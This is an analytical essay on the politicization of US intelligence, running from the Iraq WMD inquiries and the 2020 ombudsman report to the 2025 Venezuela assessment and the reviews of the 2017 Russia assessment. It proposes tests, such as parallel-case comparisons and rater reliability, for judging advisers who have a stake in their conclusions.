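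After 11 September, officials had good reason to ask about al-Qaida more than once. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that their probing questions had improved the CIA's work, and some analysts said the questions had led them to information they had overlooked. But analysts would also find overlooked information in the example, where each new search finds something. Finding it improves an assessment only if someone also searches for evidence on the other side.

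### "Were your arms twisted?"

The WMD Commission, chaired by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials and reported in March 2005. At the 2007 hearing, Senator James Inhofe said that both the commission and the Senate Intelligence Committee had unanimously concluded that nobody had pressured intelligence analysts.

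Pillar thinks the inquiries asked the wrong question. At a public Council on Foreign Relations discussion in 2006, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said they had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and the analysts had naturally said no. He believes politicization usually works less directly. Officials' questions determine where agencies spend their time. Analysts who know what the government wants may choose slightly different words without noticing. Managers may approve a welcome draft more easily than an unwelcome one, an inconsistency the commission itself had noted. Pillar (2006), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, wrote that analysts "felt a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction".

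The two positions are compatible, because many people may have adjusted their work to avoid trouble even if nobody ordered an analyst to change a judgment. Interviews are good at uncovering orders and threats, which people remember, but much worse at uncovering a shift in someone's own reasoning. The forensic experts, for example, saw bias in others but not in themselves.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?*, a commentary critical of Pillar, argues that his own evidence points to pressure from inside the agencies rather than from the administration. Pillar answers that managers treated drafts unequally because they didn't want to give policymakers unwelcome assessments. If so, the managers made the decision because of the administration. The source of the pressure matters for assigning blame, but the effect is the same for someone relying on the analysis.

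Pillar's argument is hard to refute, because an influence too subtle for analysts to notice would leave few traces. But if managers favoured welcome drafts, unwelcome drafts of similar quality should have taken longer to pass review or been rewritten more. Investigators might find this difference in review records, but probably not through more interviews.

He also has a stake, because he oversaw the agencies' assessments of Iraq, and blaming the political climate is more comfortable for him than blaming poor analysis. The Washington Examiner's *“Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* adds that he disagreed with the war policy, since he thought containment was working. But he conceded in 2006 that without politicization, the agencies' judgments on Iraq's weapons would probably not have been fundamentally different, and the changes would have been in wording, caveats and emphasis.

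### Errors that people without the stake also made

Many people who did not want a war also believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Pillar writes that the Clinton administration, congressional Democrats, and most other Western governments and intelligence services had shared the Bush administration's view of Iraq's weapons. Many people abroad who held this view also believed that deterrence was working, so they did not need the weapons as an argument for invasion.

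In the National Intelligence Estimate, State's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, the Energy Department about the tubes and the Air Force about the drones. None of them recorded a dissent in the main findings about whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. Since these agencies were willing to disagree in writing, fear of the administration is a poor explanation for their agreement on that point. The Energy Department accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, though it rejected the main piece of evidence.

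The agencies' agreement makes it less likely that the American desire for war caused the error. But agencies that share sources or assumptions don't test the conclusion independently.

The claims about al-Qaida were less widely shared. Tenet told Congress that there was "solid reporting" of high-level contacts over a decade, and reporting that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members to use poisons and gases. The policy office was right that its critics tended to overlook these statements. But according to Pillar, no agency assessment described anything close to an alliance. Feith's staff read many of the same reports and told the White House of a "mature, symbiotic relationship".

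A stake in the conclusion is therefore a more plausible explanation for the al-Qaida briefing than for the basic error about weapons. But the briefing may also reflect a different starting assumption, since Feith's staff openly rejected the analysts' assumption that secular and religious enemies of the United States wouldn't cooperate with each other.

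## Russia, China and Venezuela: loyalty and pressure in US intelligence, 2020–2026

Investigators of the Iraq intelligence mostly asked whether officials had pressured analysts. Barry Zulauf, who examined American intelligence on foreign threats to the 2020 election, concluded that both officials and analysts had politicized it.

Zulauf was the intelligence agencies' analytic ombudsman. Congress created the post after the intelligence failure on Iraq so that analysts could complain of bias or politicization without going through their own managers. He could interview people in confidence and collect their emails. But he worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, and he had to investigate its leaders. Ombudsmen from three agencies had already brought him complaints when the heads of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a review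 in October 2020. He replied on 6 January 2021 with a 14-page ODNI report.

President Trump had publicly accepted Vladimir Putin's denials of Russian interference and did not welcome analysis of it, as a Council on Foreign Relations article recounts. Evidence of Chinese interference could help justify his administration's policies towards China. An official loyal to Trump therefore had a reason to play down Russian interference, and an analyst who opposed his China policies had a reason to play down Chinese interference.

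### What happened to the Russia analysis

Russia analysts told Zulauf that they had clear and credible evidence of Russian attempts to influence the election. They said managers delayed it or didn't want to take it to policymakers, saying it wasn't well received. He describes three documents that changed or departed from the analysts' views as officials prepared them.

In March 2020 Bill Evanina, the government's head of counterintelligence, received talking points on election threats. They drew selectively on existing reports, and Zulauf couldn't find anyone who admitted to writing them. Emails showed that the drafters knew about the analysts' objections and didn't fully address them. Evanina said he had assumed the talking points represented the agencies' agreed view because the officials who gave them to him said so, which shows that a person who delivers a distorted summary may not know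 it is distorted.

In May the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, published a memo on election threats. Analysts had broadly agreed on the early drafts, but the council's chair rewrote the opening to begin with what the agencies didn't know. The analysts thought this buried the warning, while he said it was good practice to set out the gaps first. Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence, held the memo for weeks, and Zulauf says it went through "what appears to be politically motivated editing".

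The chair's defence is reasonable on its face. The editors of the 2002 White Paper on Iraq made the threat look greater by removing an admission of ignorance. In this case a manager moved such admissions to the top, which the analysts thought made the threat look smaller. The number of caveats therefore doesn't show which way a report leans. It would help to know whether the chair also put the gaps first in memos on China.

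The council's August assessment reused sentences that analysts had drafted early in the year, although the agencies had published newer conclusions since. The old sentences were technically accurate, so someone checking them against their source would have found nothing wrong and could have noticed the problem only by comparing dates.

ODNI's leaders told Zulauf that they were trying to deliver intelligence in a form the administration would read, and he thought some of their changes were probably justified. No official described an edit in openly political terms. Loyalty usually affects framing in this way. An official who wants the president to keep reading removes a phrase that would annoy him, and can honestly call this good communication. After several officials do the same, the president may read something the analysts no longer recognise.

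Zulauf also had ODNI's standards office check the finished reports from January to October 2020 against the analytic standards, and the reviewers found no evidence of politicization. He had expected any signs of it to be in the editing and coordination behind the reports, and he found them there. An evaluator who saw only the final text would have passed these reports, even using all nine tradecraft standards.

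His evidence has gaps too. He didn't interview Grenell, who had left ODNI and was no longer within his remit, and he kept many details for a classified briefing. Outsiders can't read the emails to judge the editing.

### Analysts with a stake of their own

Zulauf wrote that China analysts "appeared reluctant" to have their work brought forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's policies. In his paraphrase, they were saying, "I don't want our intelligence used to support those policies." He doesn't say how many analysts he meant or identify a judgment that any of them softened. But if he was right, they broke the same analytic standard as an official who edits a report to please the president.

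Officials at the National Intelligence Council wanted to record an alternative view of China's activities, and told Zulauf that CIA managers had tried to suppress it. When two of the officials wrote it up separately in October 2020, the managers pressed colleagues on loan from the CIA, who would eventually have to return to work there, to withdraw their support. Zulauf concluded that there had been "politicization from above and below".

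The agencies' eventual assessment, declassified as ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), includes a dissent by the National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, who thought China had taken some steps to undermine Trump's re-election. John Ratcliffe, Grenell's successor, complained that the lone dissent gave the "false impression" that only one analyst disagreed (The Washington Times, 2021). According to Zulauf, two officers wrote the October memo, which gives the complaint some support.

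Ratcliffe had a stake in what he was criticizing, because he had insisted on putting material about China into the August assessment, knowing that most analysts disagreed. He told Zulauf, "I know my conclusions are right, based on the intelligence that I see." Zulauf accepted that a director may reach his own conclusion if the intelligence supports it, but objected to presenting it as the agencies' agreed view.

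Pressure can also bias the people who resist it. Zulauf thought analysts remembered how officials had used intelligence before the Iraq war, felt they had to fight to protect their work, and "may have lost their own objectivity" as a result. An analyst who expects her manager to weaken a warning has a reason to write it more strongly than the evidence supports.

Commentators soon used the report as evidence for one side. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*, stated as fact what Zulauf had said "appeared" to be so, although the article's opening sentence kept the word. The National Interest's *Depoliticizing Intelligence* attributed to the ombudsman the observation that analysis was "delayed, distorted or obstructed". The report describes this as a view widely shared among analysts, although the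 ombudsmen did agree that there was a pattern of delay. AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (2026) includes a claim that Zulauf found analysts had disdain for the "vulgarian" Trump. That word does not appear in the unclassified report and may come from the unpublished comments that the item also mentions.

A reader who treats "appears" as proof against Grenell must also treat "appeared" as proof against the China analysts, unless they can point to a difference in the evidence. There is one, because Zulauf had emails documenting the delay to the May memo.

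### Testing two cases by one definition

Zulauf thought the dispute had begun largely because Russia analysts and China analysts defined "influence" and "interference" differently. The National Intelligence Council had published a lexicon for Russian influence efforts in 2017, but it wasn't widely known and had no equivalent for China. Policymakers noticed that the agencies wrote more often, or with more confidence, about one country than the other, even when the potential effects of the two countries' activities seemed very similar to them. Ratcliffe likewise complained in January 2021 that analysts used "different terminology" for "the same malign actions", according to The Washington Times.

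Suppose two countries each run fake social media accounts that attack the same candidate. The agencies have intercepted orders from country A's leaders to swing the election, but know nothing about what country B's leaders intended. The analysts who cover A count any covert message aimed at voters as influence, while those who cover B count only covert messages that leaders ordered with the aim of changing the result.

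| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Covert messages aimed at voters | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders ordered them to change the result | Yes | Not known |
| Verdict if each team uses its own definition | Influence | No influence |
| Verdict if both use the broad definition | Influence | Influence |
| Verdict if both use the narrow definition | Influence | Not known |

Each team can defend its own verdict, but a president who reads "influence" for A and "no influence" for B will believe that the two countries behaved differently, when the only difference is in what the agencies intercepted. The narrow definition doesn't support "no influence" for B either, because the analysts covering B have treated missing evidence about intentions as evidence of innocence.

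An evaluator can look for this with a parallel-case test, which applies one written definition to a case where the adviser would welcome a finding and to a similar case where the adviser would not. She should:

1. Write the definition before looking at either case, as a list of conditions that someone could check.
2. Decide how much evidence each condition needs, and what to conclude when there is none.
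3. Go through the conditions for both cases, marking each "met", "not met" or "not known".
4. If the verdicts differ, ask the adviser which condition accounts for it and what evidence shows the difference.

The order matters because an adviser who already knows the facts can nearly always find a definition that includes one case and excludes the other. If there is already a definition, as there was in the 2017 lexicon, the evaluator should start with that. Otherwise, someone who doesn't care about the outcome should write one.

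It also helps to have A's analysts apply the definition to B's case and vice versa, preferably with the countries' names removed, although experts will often guess them. Zulauf similarly recommended that Russia and China analysts spend time in each other's units.

The test requires much less access than a full-record comparison and less control than an experiment that assigns the stake at random. But real cases never match exactly, so an adviser accused of a double standard can usually find a difference to justify it. For example, Country B's accounts may have reached a thousand people and Country A's ten million. The evaluator then has to judge whether the adviser would have thought the difference important if it had supported the opposite conclusion. This is easier if the evaluator asked the adviser beforehand which differences would matter.

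A failed test doesn't show that the analysts had a motive. Zulauf thought the differences between the Russia and China analysts were unintentional and arose because the two groups had different information and rarely compared methods. Consistent verdicts also don't prove that the definition is a good one, because someone who defines influence as any criticism of American policy can apply that definition to every country and reach absurd conclusions about all of them.

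### The Venezuela assessment

In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Julia Curlee, then the acting senior director for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, passed on the request and describes what followed in *What They Want to Hear* (2026). The question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law. The administration wanted to use the law to deport Venezuelans, and a "yes" would have strengthened its case in court.

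The council concluded that Tren de Aragua hadn't entered the United States at the direction of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to Curlee, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, denounced the finding, and her chief of staff, Joe Kent, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" it. The acting chair refused, and Gabbard had him escorted out of the building. In May 2025, she dismissed two senior officials over the assessment.

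The administration says it was removing politics from intelligence. Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters, and a spokesperson quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations said the aim was "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". According to Just Security, Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, told a Cabinet meeting in April 2025 that the agency was being restructured to eliminate politicization by "bad actors in the past".

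That explanation is possible in principle, since Zulauf had found analysts who seemed to let their policy views affect their work. But it states only a general aim, which can't show that these two officials were biased. To show that, somebody would have to identify a passage in the assessment, the standard it broke and the evidence it ignored. The dismissals also coincided with deep staff cuts. Gabbard reduced her office by about 40% in 2025, according to *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Cuts on that scale could explain why the two officials lost their jobs, but on Curlee's account the removal followed a refusal to reconsider one judgment.

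Curlee has a stake in this story. The CIA dismissed her in 2025, and PBS News Hour's *Ousted CIA officer warns politics undermining intelligence* (2026) reports that she has written about being targeted as a transgender woman. She has first-hand knowledge of how the question reached the council, but not of everything else she describes. Engelsberg Ideas' *An attack on US intelligence* gives a similar but more cautious account of the dismissals, saying "evidence suggests" the officials lost their posts for refusing to alter the assessment.

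Even if every detail of her account is right, it shows only that powerful people wanted a different answer, not that the assessment was distorted. The pressure was towards "yes" and the analysts wrote "no", so the pressure is a reason to trust the published conclusion more. Under the likelihood ratios used for the reading programme, a conclusion that could get analysts fired is usually better evidence than one that could get them promoted.

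The analysts might still have favored one conclusion, for example because they opposed the deportations. An evaluator could check for that with a parallel-case test. The evaluator would write down what it means for a government to direct an armed group, as opposed to tolerating it or taking its money, and then see whether the same analysts required as much evidence when they judged other governments and groups.

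Asking analysts to think again isn't improper in itself. Ratcliffe was right when he told Zulauf in 2020 that senior leaders don't politicize analysis merely by asking questions about it. The content of the request matters more than the fact that it was made. Analysts have a reason to change their minds if an official points to three intercepts they overlooked, but if he complains only that the conclusion is awkward, they learn only what he wants.

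### Reports that nobody writes

Curlee had earlier faced a much cruder kind of pressure. In Baghdad in March 2005, Curlee recalls, a general who was about to speak to the president sat down at her laptop, changed "minimal progress" to "progress" and deleted a graph of rising attacks. She printed the result. Anyone with the earlier draft could have quickly found both changes.

If she had known in advance what he would do, she might have left out the graph herself, and no earlier draft would have contained it. Well-known penalties can lead analysts to censor themselves, leaving nothing to edit. Besides the Venezuela dismissals, American analysts saw Gabbard revoke 37 security clearances in August 2025, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lose his job after a preliminary report that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The CIA also retracted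 or revised 19 reports in February 2026. Curlee argues that an institution in this position has been taught to be silent and doesn't need an order.

An ombudsman is poorly placed to find papers that analysts decided not to write, because analysts are less likely to complain about those than about work that others changed or delayed. Zulauf's inquiry began with complaints of the second kind, and he could then look for the related emails.

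Silence of this kind also misleads the reader. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a policy has a serious flaw, and that analysts would notice any flaw and never raise a false alarm. If they report 90% of flaws, a president who hears nothing can lower his estimate to 2% (0.02 out of 0.82). If fear reduces the reporting rate to 30%, he should lower it only to 15% (0.14 out of 0.94). A president who doesn't realise that his analysts have become afraid will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of six, even if every report he receives is accurate.

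Fear can also affect wording. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* argues that analysts under pressure hedge and make confident assessments about fewer things. Omission occurs under more than one administration. The Intercept (2024) reported that the intelligence scholar John Gentry has described "politicization by omission" in the Obama years, when he says analysts left out issues because the results "might displease superiors".

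An evaluator can look for signs that analysts are avoiding certain subjects by counting the reports written on them. Suppose an office used to produce 100 papers a year, 20 of them on subjects where the findings might anger the White House. It then loses 40% of its staff and produces 60. If staff cuts were the only cause, about 12 of the 60 should be on those subjects. If there are only 4, while papers on other subjects have fallen from 80 to 56, the cuts don't fully explain the drop. Analysts may be afraid to write about those subjects, or policymakers may have stopped asking about them. Records of requests and abandoned drafts would help distinguish the two explanations.

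She can look for excessive hedging by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Suppose analysts called 50 unwelcome outcomes "likely" (55 to 80%) and 45 of them happened, while welcome outcomes with the same label happened about 70% of the time. Even if each unwelcome outcome had an 80% chance, 45 or more would happen only about 5% of the time. That would suggest analysts were understating what they knew when the news was bad. This check needs many reasonably independent outcomes, and the policy may have failed by the time they are available.

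### Asking the analysts

The CIA's ombudsman asks staff every year about political influence on the objectivity of analysis. In July 2026 Shane Harris of The Atlantic reported that the number of employees worried about it had "gone up significantly" since Trump's return. Respondents objected to Gabbard's revocation of security clearances and to a political climate in which the president misrepresented intelligence, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). Some said they felt pressure to reach preferred conclusions.

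Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic summary of the same article, adds that most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers, who they said still protected the independence of analysis. It also reports the reply of Liz Lyons, the CIA's head of public affairs, who said the agency was committed to giving policymakers independent analysis and pointed to successful recent military and intelligence operations as evidence that it was still effective. That doesn't answer the analysts' complaint, because an agency can help to capture someone and still avoid writing about subjects that would anger the president.

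The account leaves out most of what an evaluator would need. The CIA hasn't published the results, and Harris relied on anonymous descriptions from several people. The survey was voluntary, and in excerpts quoted by Outside the Beltway, an American politics blog, he acknowledges that it isn't clear how many of the thousands of eligible staff replied.

Differences in response rates could distort the result in either direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 analysts are worried. If 60% of the worried analysts reply and 20% of the others do, 25% of the replies will express worry. If the worried analysts are afraid to answer and only 10% of them reply, the figure will be about 5%. Comparing one year with the next removes this problem only if the same kinds of people keep answering, and dismissals and resignations may have changed who answers.

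An earlier ODNI survey, from 2021–22, is more useful because its results for the Office of Naval Intelligence include the number of people behind each percentage, such as 37 out of 124, and it had a section on the distortion or suppression of analysis. The wording of such questions matters a great deal. In 2015, amid a dispute over edits to reports on the war against Islamic State, over 65% of respondents at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, reported distorted or suppressed analysis, but that figure combined politicization with ordinary editorial disagreement.

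Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, told Reuters in November 2026 that he had seen a separate, legally required survey, and that in 2025 staff across the agencies had begun to "feel very real political pressure". The Jerusalem Post reports that he was about to chair the House intelligence committee and planned to investigate whether analysts had censored themselves. He has a political stake in finding that they had, and the survey he cited isn't public either. But his committee could ask for the response counts, question wording and results for earlier years, and compare them with the list of reports that the agencies stopped writing.

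## Reviews of the 2016 assessment on Russia, and reviewers with a stake of their own

The House intelligence committee, which Himes expected to chair, had already investigated political influence on intelligence once, under Republican control. It examined the agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA have also reviewed that assessment, so an evaluator can compare the findings of three reviewers with different stakes.

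President Obama ordered the assessment on 6 December 2016. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy, damage Hillary Clinton, and help Donald Trump win. Most of the later argument concerns the assessment's judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in that judgment, while the NSA had only "moderate confidence".

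### Three reviews of one document

The senators published their findings in 2020 in the fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Members of both parties attended every interview.

Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, commissioned the House report in 2017, and two majority staff members wrote it, according to the committee's *Statement from Committee Spokesperson* (2025). The committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025) describes what material the two staff members could see. Tulsi Gabbard released a redacted version of the report in July 2025.

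The third review was the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, ordered it in May 2025, and his analysts finished it the following month.

| | Senate Intelligence Committee | House Intelligence Committee majority staff | CIA analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The committee, unanimously | Nunes | Ratcliffe |
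| What they could see | Source documents; interviews and hearings with over 40 officers | Over 1,000 documents, including every raw report cited; 20 interviews | CIA material already given to congressional investigators |
| Process | Rushed, but without political pressure | Unnecessarily rushed | Rushed, with "excessive involvement of agency heads" |
| Sources | Support every line of analysis, "with varying substantiation" | Three of the 15 behind "aspired" were flawed | One credible but ambiguous report was central to "aspired" |
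| Confidence in "aspired" | Both levels were reasonable | The judgment broke the analytic standards | Should have been moderate |
| Assessment as a whole | Sound | Mostly sound | "Defensible" |

None of the three rejected the main finding, that Russia interfered. Even a hostile account, emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), records that the House staff's first conclusion was that most of the judgments were sound. The staff objected to the judgments about Putin's preference for Trump, which they said broke six analytic standards, according to Pentchoukov (2025).

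Trump has called Russian interference "a total hoax" (The Japan Times), so his allies had a reason to discredit the assessment and his opponents had a reason to defend it. The Senate committee's endorsement carries more weight because its chairman was a Republican. Ratcliffe had challenged the Russia investigation for years. As Director of National Intelligence, he declassified Russian claims damaging to Democrats while acknowledging that they might not be true (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

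Ratcliffe's analysts had a stake in both criticising and defending the assessment, because they worked for a director who disliked it but their own agency had drafted it. They criticised one judgment and praised much of the rest, which might reflect those competing stakes or an honest reading.

### What the senators' questions could miss

The senators asked whether the intelligence presented supported the analysis, whether the tradecraft was sound, and whether the committee accepted the conclusion. Answering the first question can't reveal selective evidence, because it involves checking only the intelligence presented. Similarly, checking three favourable drug studies wouldn't reveal that seven others had been left out.

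The CIA's reviewers found that the drafters had quoted part of a credible report to support the first two aims but left out a part that conflicted with the "aspired" judgment. The drafters also didn't cite a small body of other credible reporting suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The House staff made a similar complaint.

But the CIA's reviewers worked from material their agency had given Congress, and the House staff could not search the agencies' raw reporting themselves. The staff said they had no way of knowing about relevant reports that nobody had cited or handed over. Those reports might weaken or strengthen the judgment about Putin.

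The senators reported hearing no significant criticism of the process in their interviews, and every witness denied seeing any attempt to politicize the findings. But the emails from the time that the CIA's reviewers quoted included criticism from inside the agency. On 30 December 2016, the two heads of the CIA centre responsible for Russia urged John Brennan, then the agency's director, to remove the "aspired" judgment, arguing that it was weakly supported and the paper didn't need it.

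The drafters told the CIA, as they had told the senators, that they had felt no pressure to reach particular conclusions. But the agencies met only once to go through the draft together, and one business day before that meeting Brennan told the CIA's workforce that he and the other agency heads had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. Pillar thought the Iraq inquiries had missed this kind of indirect pressure.

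### The dossier and the ambiguous clause

The reviews also disagree about whether the body of the assessment used the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. At the FBI's insistence, the agencies attached a two-page summary of the dossier. The senators found that the drafters hadn't used this material in the body of the assessment or to support any judgment. The CIA's reviewers and the House staff both found a reference to it in the main text, as the fourth item supporting the judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump.

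The dossier probably didn't produce the judgment, because the word "aspired" was already in the draft that the agencies discussed on 19 December, and the drafters first learned of the dossier the next day. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* argues that the CIA's review corroborates their view that the dossier "played no role" in the conclusions. The dates support that view of how the judgment was formed. But the CIA's reviewers also wrote that citing the dossier had "implicitly elevated unsubstantiated claims" into supporting evidence, so it did affect how the drafters presented their case.

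Without the dossier, the judgment rested on one secret CIA report, the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and the reasoning that harming one of two candidates helps the other. A senior CIA officer said of one clause in the secret report that "five people read it five ways". According to The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*, the clause said that Putin was "counting on" a Trump victory, and the House staff found that many officials took this to mean that he expected one, which he could do without wanting it.

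That reading fits badly with another of the House staff's arguments. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) summarizes their report as saying that Putin held back his most damaging material on Clinton because Moscow thought her victory was inevitable. If so, he didn't expect Trump to win, unless he had changed his mind after July, when the CIA collected the intelligence.

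The CIA's reviewers examined the raw intelligence and concluded that the drafters' interpretation fit it best. This is one of the more persuasive findings in the three reviews, because the reviewers had little to gain from reporting it to Ratcliffe.

Readers can check the reasoning behind their criticism of the confidence level without having to trust them. According to the assessment's own annex, "high confidence" generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but the drafters had emphasised one report. "Moderate confidence" meant credible information without enough corroboration, which fairly describes what the drafters had. The senators' view that both levels were reasonable is hard to reconcile with those definitions.

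Even the NSA's more cautious position came from a director who may have had a stake in it. Admiral Michael Rogers had met Trump in November 2016 to discuss becoming Director of National Intelligence. He told the senators that the meeting had "zero impact" on his work. Nobody can verify that, but the annex supports the confidence level he chose, whatever his reasons were.

### Which evidence counts

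emptywheel complains that the House staff considered only intelligence available by 29 December 2016. They therefore ignored, for example, an email published in July 2017 in which an intermediary offered Donald Trump Jr. help as part of the Russian government's "support for Mr. Trump". This is a poor objection to a review of the drafting, since the drafters couldn't have cited an email they hadn't seen. It would be a good objection to anyone who claimed that the judgment was false.

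The blog's better objection is that the House staff didn't keep to their own cut-off. To show that Russia sometimes opposed Trump, they cited an indictment from February 2018. They also relied on claims in Russian intelligence documents. According to emptywheel, they left out a claim in those documents that the FBI's director favoured the Republicans and would probably prolong his investigation of Clinton until the election. If Putin believed that, he had less need to release more material himself. If emptywheel is right about the omission, the House staff quoted the convenient parts of a source, as they had accused the drafters of doing.

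The senators made a different mistake about timing. They were reassured by intelligence collected after the assessment was published, which they said continued to reinforce it. But later intelligence can't show that the analysts had enough evidence when they wrote the assessment.

### What the director told the public

Readers can check Ratcliffe's two public statements against his analysts' review, just as they can check the 2002 White Paper on Iraq against its classified source. The statements are a press release, CIA (2025), and a post on X that The Japan Times quotes.

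| Subject | The analysts' review | Ratcliffe's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment as a whole | "Defensible", with much of its tradecraft "robust" | Neither verdict mentioned |
| Political atmosphere | Arose partly from leaks and officials' conflicting statements | Agency heads "created a politically charged environment" |
| Analysts | Drafters didn't feel pressed towards a conclusion; Brennan overruled senior objections to the dossier | Officials "silenced career professionals" |
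| Motive | The rush "raised questions about a potential political motive" | "All to get Trump" |

The review gives Ratcliffe some support. Brennan overruled experienced colleagues, and he and the other agency heads shut two intelligence agencies out of the process. But the colleagues he overruled weren't silenced, since they had put their objections in writing, and the review raised a question about a motive without finding that one existed. The changes all point in one direction, and they omit the verdict a reader most needed.

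The reviewers had made that omission easier. As The Japan Times points out, they first used the word "defensible" at the bottom of the seventh of eight pages, after praising the tradecraft.

Gabbard went further with the House report, saying in the ODNI release that Obama and his team had promoted an assessment "they knew was false". The release called this a "treasonous conspiracy". Its list of the report's key findings leaves out the first, that most of the assessment's judgments were sound. The release also cites a draft intelligence briefing which said that Russian actors had not affected vote counts. This doesn't contradict the assessment, which was about attempts to influence voters and didn't claim that vote counts had been affected.

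### Charges of bias as a political weapon

Scholars usually distinguish politicization by officials from politicization by analysts. The historian Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, proposed a third kind, in which politicians use intelligence, or accuse someone of politicizing it, to gain an advantage in a policy dispute. He predicted such accusations would be most common where the evidence is inconclusive and the stakes are high.

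His main example concerns Democrats. In September 2002 senators asked for a new estimate on Iraq's weapons, although the agencies had already published plenty about them. The request let critics say that the White House had chosen its policy before consulting the intelligence. When the estimate arrived, Democratic senators had a few passages cleared for release and gave them to the press, which reported that the passages contradicted the president. Warner suggests that some senators may have wanted the estimate for this purpose, but he acknowledges that a coming vote on war was reason enough to ask for one, and his evidence doesn't show which motive they had.

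Accusers with an obvious stake are sometimes right. In July 1970 President Nixon complained to his intelligence advisory board that the CIA had played down North Vietnam's use of the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville to ship arms, and suggested that it might have done so deliberately. Nixon saw the CIA as a refuge for liberals who opposed him. But a CIA historian later interviewed surviving participants and found that some had been determined not to give the military an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia. The historian concluded that policy preferences had reinforced the analysts' other errors.

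An evaluator should therefore ask the accuser, like any adviser with a stake, for the full list of evidence, including whatever favours the accused.

### Nineteen retracted reports

The president appoints the members of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the modern version of Nixon's board. The board identified the 19 reports that the CIA retracted or revised in February 2026. According to the press release CIA (2026), the board examined hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, agreed that these 19 had breached the analytic standards and hadn't been "independent of political consideration".

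The CIA published redacted versions of three:

- a January 2015 report on pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa
- a July 2020 report on how contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development
- an October 2021 report on women who promote violent white extremism

The press release doesn't quote a biased passage or identify evidence that the authors ignored. It also doesn't explain how the board chose which reports to read, or specify how many of the 19 the agency withdrew rather than revised.

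Brian O'Neill, a former senior intelligence officer who once reviewed the President's Daily Brief, read the three reports for The Contrarian. He found that they made clear judgments, cited sources and gave no policy advice. Other former officials told reporters that the reports reflected the policy priorities of their time. That explanation fits the contraception report less well, which appeared during Trump's first term. Ratcliffe stressed that all three predated his time as CIA director. But by July 2020 he was Director of National Intelligence, though that job didn't involve approving individual CIA reports.

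O'Neill is defending his old profession and openly criticizes the administration, so he has a stake too. Still, the CIA presumably chose examples that would support its case well. If those three look sound, the other 16 are probably no worse, unless the worst ones were too secret to publish or the redactions hide the faults.

He argues that a report's topic isn't evidence of politicization. That is right about a single report, which somebody may have requested, but less convincing about a whole programme of work. If analysts wrote 40 unrequested papers on contraception and none on food shortages in the same countries, their choice of subjects would reveal something about their interests, even if every paper was accurate. The CIA has a record of who requested each report, which would help to settle this.

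To show that a report is biased, a reviewer has to find a fault that would remain if the subject were different. Suppose the reviewer replaces the LGBT activists in the 2015 report with Christian converts, keeping the same kinds of sources and degree of certainty. If the altered report also overstates its evidence, the original has a real fault. If the reviewer would retract the original but accept the altered version, the reviewer is objecting to the topic.

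### How consistently people apply the standards

A reviewer with no stake may still be unreliable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 raters score 64 analytical reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the analytic standards. Even after training and practice, individual raters agreed poorly with one another. Scores averaged across groups of raters had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report. In a second paper, on ODNI's role as an ombudsman, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman reported two more experiments in which people had trouble applying the standards reliably.

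Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between raters. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Suppose *r* is 0.35, which most researchers would call poor.

| Raters averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.89 |

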